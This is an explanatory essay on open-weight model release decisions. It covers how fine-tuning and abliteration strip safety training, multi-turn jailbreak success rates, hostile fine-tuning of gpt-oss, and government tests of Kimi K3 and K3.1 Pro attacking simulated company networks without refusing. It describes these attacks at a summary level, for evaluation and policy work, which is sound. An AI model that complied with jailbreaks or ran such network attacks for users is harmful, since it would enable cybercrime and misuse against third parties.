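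Developers don't yet have a good way to prevent people from removing a model's safety training. According to Casper and colleagues, fine-tuning usually undoes the best available safety training within dozens of steps, where a step is one update of the weights. Some developers report that their methods withstand thousands of examples, but outside testers have confirmed resistance to only a few hundred steps. Even thousands of steps might take an attacker just minutes and cost tens of dollars. People also share the modified models. One common editing method is called "abliteration", and *Guardrails Under Test* (2026), a commentary on terrorist misuse of AI, treats abliterated open-weight models as a separate problem.

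In Cisco's tests, multi-turn attack success rates ranged from 26% for Gemma to 93% for Mistral Large-2. But someone with the weights could probably get either model to comply with nearly every request, so the important difference for that person is in the models' knowledge and capabilities.

### What a multi-turn score does tell a developer

A multi-turn ASR is still a good guide to what customers could get out of a product whose deployer adds no guardrails. It also applies to people who run the unmodified model at home and try nothing more sophisticated than rephrasing a question.

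Even for these users, the score is closer to a minimum than an estimate. One of the three attacks on DeepSeek-V4-Pro needed only an ordinary user message, so a customer could paste it into an unprotected product.

The score doesn't measure the worst harm a model could enable after release. A model with a multi-turn ASR of 10% could, with its refusals removed, guide a beginner through making a dangerous pathogen. Another model could have an ASR of 90% but contain no information about pathogens beyond what is in a school textbook. The second model would be much safer to publish, even though it would be a worse basis for a public chatbot.

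### The decision in steps

A developer can put the two kinds of evidence in order:

1. Measure what the model can do with its safeguards removed.
2. Compare that with what people can already get elsewhere.
3. Test how easily someone with only chat access can misuse the model.
4. Decide what to tell deployers and what to give them.
5. Choose between full release, staged release and no release.

The order matters because a bad result in the first two steps can rule out release, however well the model does in the third. But a high multi-turn ASR is usually a reason to train the model further or warn deployers. It would rule out release only if the model's likely harm came mainly from ordinary users of products built on it, and the developer had no reason to expect deployers to add guardrails.

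### Dangerous capability with the safeguards removed

OpenAI's 2025 tests of gpt-oss are the best public example of the first step. Casper and colleagues knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported the results of hostile fine-tuning before release.

Wallace and colleagues imagined a skilled team with millions of dollars' worth of computing time that could train gpt-oss a good deal further but couldn't build a model like it from scratch. They played that team themselves, using OpenAI's own training methods to try to make the model as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity.

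For biology, they removed the refusals, trained the model on specialist data and taught it to use a web browser better. One of their tests consists of long written questions about the stages of creating a biological threat. The released model scored zero because it refused to answer, so a developer who tested only that version would have recorded no ability. The altered copy scored above the approximate human expert baseline of 20%, but it still did worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures.

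In cybersecurity, the extra training made little difference. The original model had never refused the test tasks, so there were no refusals to remove, and training on 264 hacking puzzles improved its results only slightly. Neither version could complete an attack on a simulated network without hints. Most failures came from managing time badly, misusing tools, ignoring hints and abandoning promising approaches too early, rather than from a lack of hacking skill.

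OpenAI compared the results with a threshold it calls "High" capability. A model reaches this threshold in biology if it gives beginners meaningful help towards creating a known biological threat. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach High in biology, chemistry or cybersecurity, even after the fine-tuning.

This worst-case estimate may be too low. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training data was limited and their software tools were basic, and that an attacker might gain more by putting back the hazardous documents OpenAI had filtered out. They also estimate that the model would solve 75% of professional-level hacking puzzles if it had 367 tries at each. An attacker privately searching open-source code for flaws could make that many attempts, but one trying to stay unnoticed on a live system probably couldn't.

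Fine-tuning is also only one way to alter a model. Casper and colleagues list others, including removing parts of the network, merging it with another model and compressing its weights. They point out that a safeguard can resist one method and fail against another. Nobody can test every combination, so a developer should leave a margin between the model's measured capability and the level the developer considers unacceptable.

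### Marginal risk

The second step uses marginal risk, the risk with the release minus the risk without it. If criminals can already download an equally capable model, publishing another adds little risk. OpenAI gave this comparison more weight for gpt-oss than for its earlier models because it would have no meaningful way to intervene after publishing the weights.

The fine-tuned gpt-oss was one point better than OpenAI's closed model o3 on one biology test and worse on the others. In further tests with SecureBio, a non-profit, it performed about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek's R1 with a web browser. On most of OpenAI's own biology tests, some other open-weight model already scored at or near the level of the released gpt-oss. OpenAI concluded that the release might add slightly to the biological capability already available but wouldn't significantly advance it.

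OpenAI didn't fine-tune the rival models in the same way, so those models could probably have scored higher. This biases the comparison against gpt-oss and makes the conclusion a bit safer.

The choice of baseline is a weaker point. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with a version of o3 that did not refuse requests, as a stand-in for what an attacker could get from a closed model by jailbreaking it or splitting a request into harmless parts. On this reasoning, each multi-step attack that works on a closed model strengthens the case for releasing weights, because it adds to what attackers can already get. But the argument fails if closed models resist these attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reports that FAR.AI tested four closed models in July 2026 and, for two of them, found no universal jailbreak below an estimated cost of $14,000. An open-weight model of similar ability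 would give an attacker with little money something they couldn't otherwise afford. A developer should therefore compare its model with closed models as deployed, including their safeguards, and with other open-weight models after hostile fine-tuning.

Marginal risk can also accumulate across releases. Suppose each new open-weight model scores 5% higher than the best one before it. Each increase looks small, but after ten releases the best open-weight model scores 63% higher than at the start. Wallace and colleagues warn about this and recommend that developers also consider absolute risk. In practice, that means setting a capability level above which the developer won't release a model's weights, whatever others have released.

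Comparisons of ability also leave out price. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) compared open-weight and closed models on hacking tasks (*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*). One long run on a simulated network cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. It cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that got equally far, and $1.19 with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which got less far. Releasing a model's weights can therefore make this hacking ability affordable to many more people, even if the model is no more capable than the best one already available.

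### Chat-only misuse and what deployers need

The multi-turn tests belong in the third step. A developer should run them without any guardrails and with the ones it recommends, so that deployers can see how much those guardrails help.

The developer should also try every public jailbreak for its previous model. DeepSeek either didn't do this for V4-Pro or published the model anyway. Struppek and colleagues point out that such a flaw stays in downloaded copies indefinitely. The same fixed text works for every request, so one person can share it with thousands.

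gpt-oss did much worse in conversations than on single requests. The conversation tests would have been a stronger reason to publish a warning than to delay the release. OpenAI was right to advise that some developers would need extra safeguards, but a small company still has to work out which safeguards it needs.

A more useful notice to deployers would include the full test report, with results for each type of harm, and a warning if the model tends to break rules in the system prompt. Along with the weights, the developer could publish a compatible filter, recommended settings and a set of test conversations for checking whether fine-tuning has weakened the refusals. These measures are for deployers who want a safe product but lack the staff to build the safeguards themselves. They would not prevent deliberate misuse, because anyone with the weights can leave them out.

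Developers can also make their models easier to trace. Casper and colleagues describe watermarks, which are hidden signals that identify a model, and statistical methods for working out which published model an altered copy came from. Users can switch off watermarks that depend on the software generating the text, so a durable watermark has to be in the weights. Tracing doesn't prevent misuse, but it helps developers learn how people use one model before they publish the next.

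### Full, staged or no release

Full release makes sense if the model stays well below the developer's limit even with its safeguards removed, or if it adds little to what people already have and the absolute risk is acceptable. If the model is above the limit, the developer can keep it closed or publish a smaller or less capable version.

Staged release suits the cases in between. The developer first offers the model through its own service or to selected testers, watches how people use it, and publishes the weights later if nothing serious is found. This gives outside evaluators time to test the model while the developer can still withhold the weights. Staged release is only worth doing if the developer would be willing to cancel or postpone publication, so the developer should decide beforehand what results would make it do so.

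Some technical methods could add stages between closed and open release, though none is ready for large models. A developer could publish part of a model and keep the rest on its servers, but the constant traffic between the two parts slows the model down, and attackers may be able to reconstruct the missing part. It could tie the model to particular secure hardware, which many users wouldn't have. It could also publish the weights in encrypted form and control which inputs the model can process. Casper and colleagues report that current software for running encrypted models handles those with tens of millions of weights, while the leading open-weight models have hundreds of billions or more.

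### Kimi K3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot faced the same decision with a more capable model, Kimi K3. The company made K3 available through its own service on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. Between those dates, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

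They used two tests. ExploitBench contains 41 real flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser, and measures how far a model gets towards an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of a flaw. "The Last Ones" is a simulated company network with about 20 machines. A complete attack on it takes 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert around 20 hours.

| | GLM-5.2 (best earlier open-weight model) | Kimi K3 | Most capable US closed models |
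|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | Significantly higher |
| Flaws on which the model gained the ability to run any code | Not given | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average steps completed on The Last Ones | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Complete attacks on The Last Ones | Not given | 1 of 10 | 6 and 7 of 10 for the best two |

The institutes had switched off the outside safeguards on the American models to measure their full ability. They reported no such need with K3, whose safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this. A multi-turn ASR for cyberattacks would therefore have been irrelevant even to someone with only API access, because K3 didn't refuse the requests.

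UK AISI and CAISI concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if someone gave it initial access. The Last Ones is easier than a real network because it has no defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms, and a route its designers left open on purpose. But the results may also understate what an attacker could do, because the institutes ran only a few tests and didn't report fine-tuning the model first.

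Whether K3 passed the marginal-risk test depends on the baseline. The best closed models were already far better at hacking, so K3 did not introduce a new level of ability. But it was clearly better than GLM-5.2, so its release did increase the hacking ability people could download. For gpt-oss, OpenAI had checked whether another open-weight model already scored at or near its level in biology. If Moonshot had made the same check for K3 and hacking, it would probably have found no such model.

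Moonshot took more precautions with its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. It launched the model on its own service on 24 October and promised the weights by 4 November. Moonshot explained how it had measured and reduced the model's ability to write working exploits, in an account that Maier considers unusually frank for a product launch (*Kimi K3.1 Pro*, 2026). *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026) reports that the company removed cyber-related material from the training data and reinforcement-learning tasks but preserved the model's general coding skills. Moonshot said it wanted to avoid publishing "open weights that would extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

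AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on 8 December, covers three new simulated networks with stronger security than the old ones. Martin (2026) gives the details in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*. On the first network, K3.1 Pro completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts, against 2 of 10 for Claude Mythos 5, a closed model from June 2026 to which Anthropic restricts access. On a harder version, K3.1 Pro succeeded once and Mythos 5 never did. Neither completed the hardest network. With so few attempts, K3.1 Pro's small lead could easily be chance, so the results support no claim stronger than "comparable". Each successful attack with K3.1 Pro cost about $42.

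K3.1 Pro didn't refuse any of these tests, and AISI didn't have to jailbreak or alter it. But it refused nearly all of FAR.AI's direct requests, some of which were about cyberattacks, and complied in 8.4% of runs in Arena's ranking. The model's refusals evidently depend heavily on how someone presents the task, which is another reason not to base a release decision on a refusal rate.

Two things probably limited the effect of removing the cyber material, though AISI didn't test an unfiltered version, which might have been more dangerous. First, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as K3 with much more training added on top, so it probably kept whatever K3 had already learned about hacking. Second, the extra training covered hundreds of other kinds of task. When gpt-oss failed at hacking, the cause was mostly poor general skill at long tasks, so a model that gets better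 at those will probably get better at attacking networks too, even if it never practises that. Casper and colleagues list filtering data for skills such as hacking, where the harmful and useful versions are closely intertwined, as an open problem.

Moonshot's aim of not extending the absolute frontier was also modest. Moonshot can fairly say it met that aim, because OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had already completed the network that K3.1 Pro failed to complete. But a developer can meet the same aim while publishing models any distance behind the best closed ones, however dangerous those become.

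In July, AISI estimated that the best open-weight models trailed closed ones in hacking by 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. Its December results suggest that the gap has stayed about the same since then, although the best downloadable models have become more capable. Martin reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects today's best closed models to have open-weight equivalents in 2027. These estimates apply only to hacking, and AISI warns against extending them to other abilities.

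Moonshot gave outsiders about eleven days between the launch of each model and the planned publication of its weights. That was enough for a limited joint assessment of K3. For K3.1 Pro, FAR.AI published its jailbreak results on 9 November, and AISI published its hacking results a month later, when the weights were already out. In a staged release, the developer needs to hold back the weights at least until the tests that could change the decision are finished.

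### The case for openness and the case for limits

Cisco supports open release despite the high success rates it found for multi-turn attacks, provided that deployers add several layers of security. This position fits its finding that closed models are also vulnerable to these attacks. It also fits Cisco's business, since the company sells those layers. The position is sound for products, where the deployer controls the guardrails, but it doesn't address people who have the weights and can run the model without them.

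The broader case for openness begins with practical benefits, several of which AISI lists despite its considerable concern about the hacking ability of open-weight models. An organisation can run the model privately, so its data never goes to the developer, and adapt it to particular tasks for only the cost of computing. It can also rely on the model staying the same, because nobody else can change or withdraw it.

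Access to weights also matters for safety research. Most studies of why models give way over several turns relied on reading the model's internal states, which outsiders can't do with a closed model. Casper and colleagues mention that the release of DeepSeek's R1 made independent safety research on it possible. Moonshot says open-weight models can also make software safer, because more organisations can check their own systems, including old ones that get little attention.

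Open weights also give users independence from a few firms and their governments. Martin reports that in June 2026 the US government used export controls to order Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from Mythos. A hospital or bank outside the United States that relied on such a model for its defences would have had no say in that decision, but could have kept using the model if it had downloaded the weights.

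The main argument for limiting release is that publishing the weights is permanent, and the developer can no longer monitor or correct the model afterward. Uncertainty about a model's abilities is therefore a reason to wait, because the developer can still publish later.

Supporters of openness reply that delaying release achieves little if somebody else publishes a similar model. That is true of most models, but if the developer of the most capable one holds back, the rest of the world gets its abilities only when the next developer catches up. The delay could be short, but AISI regards even a few months as useful, because organisations with access to the best closed models can use that time to find and fix their weaknesses. The argument for delay is therefore stronger for hacking, where defenders can patch software, than for harms that a few months of preparation would hardly reduce.

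Both sides can accept the marginal-risk test and still disagree about a model like K3, because they choose different baselines and different limits on absolute risk. Most open-weight models are well behind the leading models, so I think the case for publishing them is strong and a poor multi-turn score doesn't change it much. If a model would become the most capable downloadable model in a dangerous subject, its developer should have to show that outsiders have tested it with the safeguards removed.

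### What the law requires

No major law sets a maximum ASR for published weights. The European Union has the most detailed requirements. Its AI Act has imposed legal duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025. Developers who publish under a free and open-source licence are exempt from some of the documentation requirements, but they must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. The download page for Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* lists the company's own licence, so whether the exemption applies would depend on that licence's terms.

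The exemption doesn't apply to models with "systemic risk", a category that the Act presumes to include any model whose training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Their developers have to test them, including with adversarial attacks, reduce the serious risks they find, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The Act doesn't forbid publishing the weights of such a model, but the developer would still have to explain how it had reduced the risks, which is hard when the guardrails no longer apply once the model is downloaded. The European Commission can ask a developer to withdraw a model from the market, but it can't retrieve copies that people have already downloaded.

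The United States has no federal law that requires developers to test a model or get permission before publishing its weights. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and to report on their assessment of catastrophic risks when they release a new model. The act leaves the decision to release the model to the developer.

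Federal policy on open weights dates from a July 2024 report by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the US Commerce Department. The report used the marginal-risk test, found too little evidence to justify restricting open weights, and recommended that the government monitor the risks and be ready to act if they grew. Two years later, Kimi K3 completed an attack on a simulated company network by itself, so the report's finding is out of date, though its method may still be valid.

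China may restrict some of its own developers. In October 2026 it proposed export controls that would ban exports of technology for generating malware with AI and restrict AI tools for finding software flaws, according to *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model*. The draft was still open for public comment when Moonshot launched K3.1 Pro. The controls' effect on open-weight models would depend on whether officials count a general-purpose model with these abilities as a hacking tool and count posting its weights online as an export.
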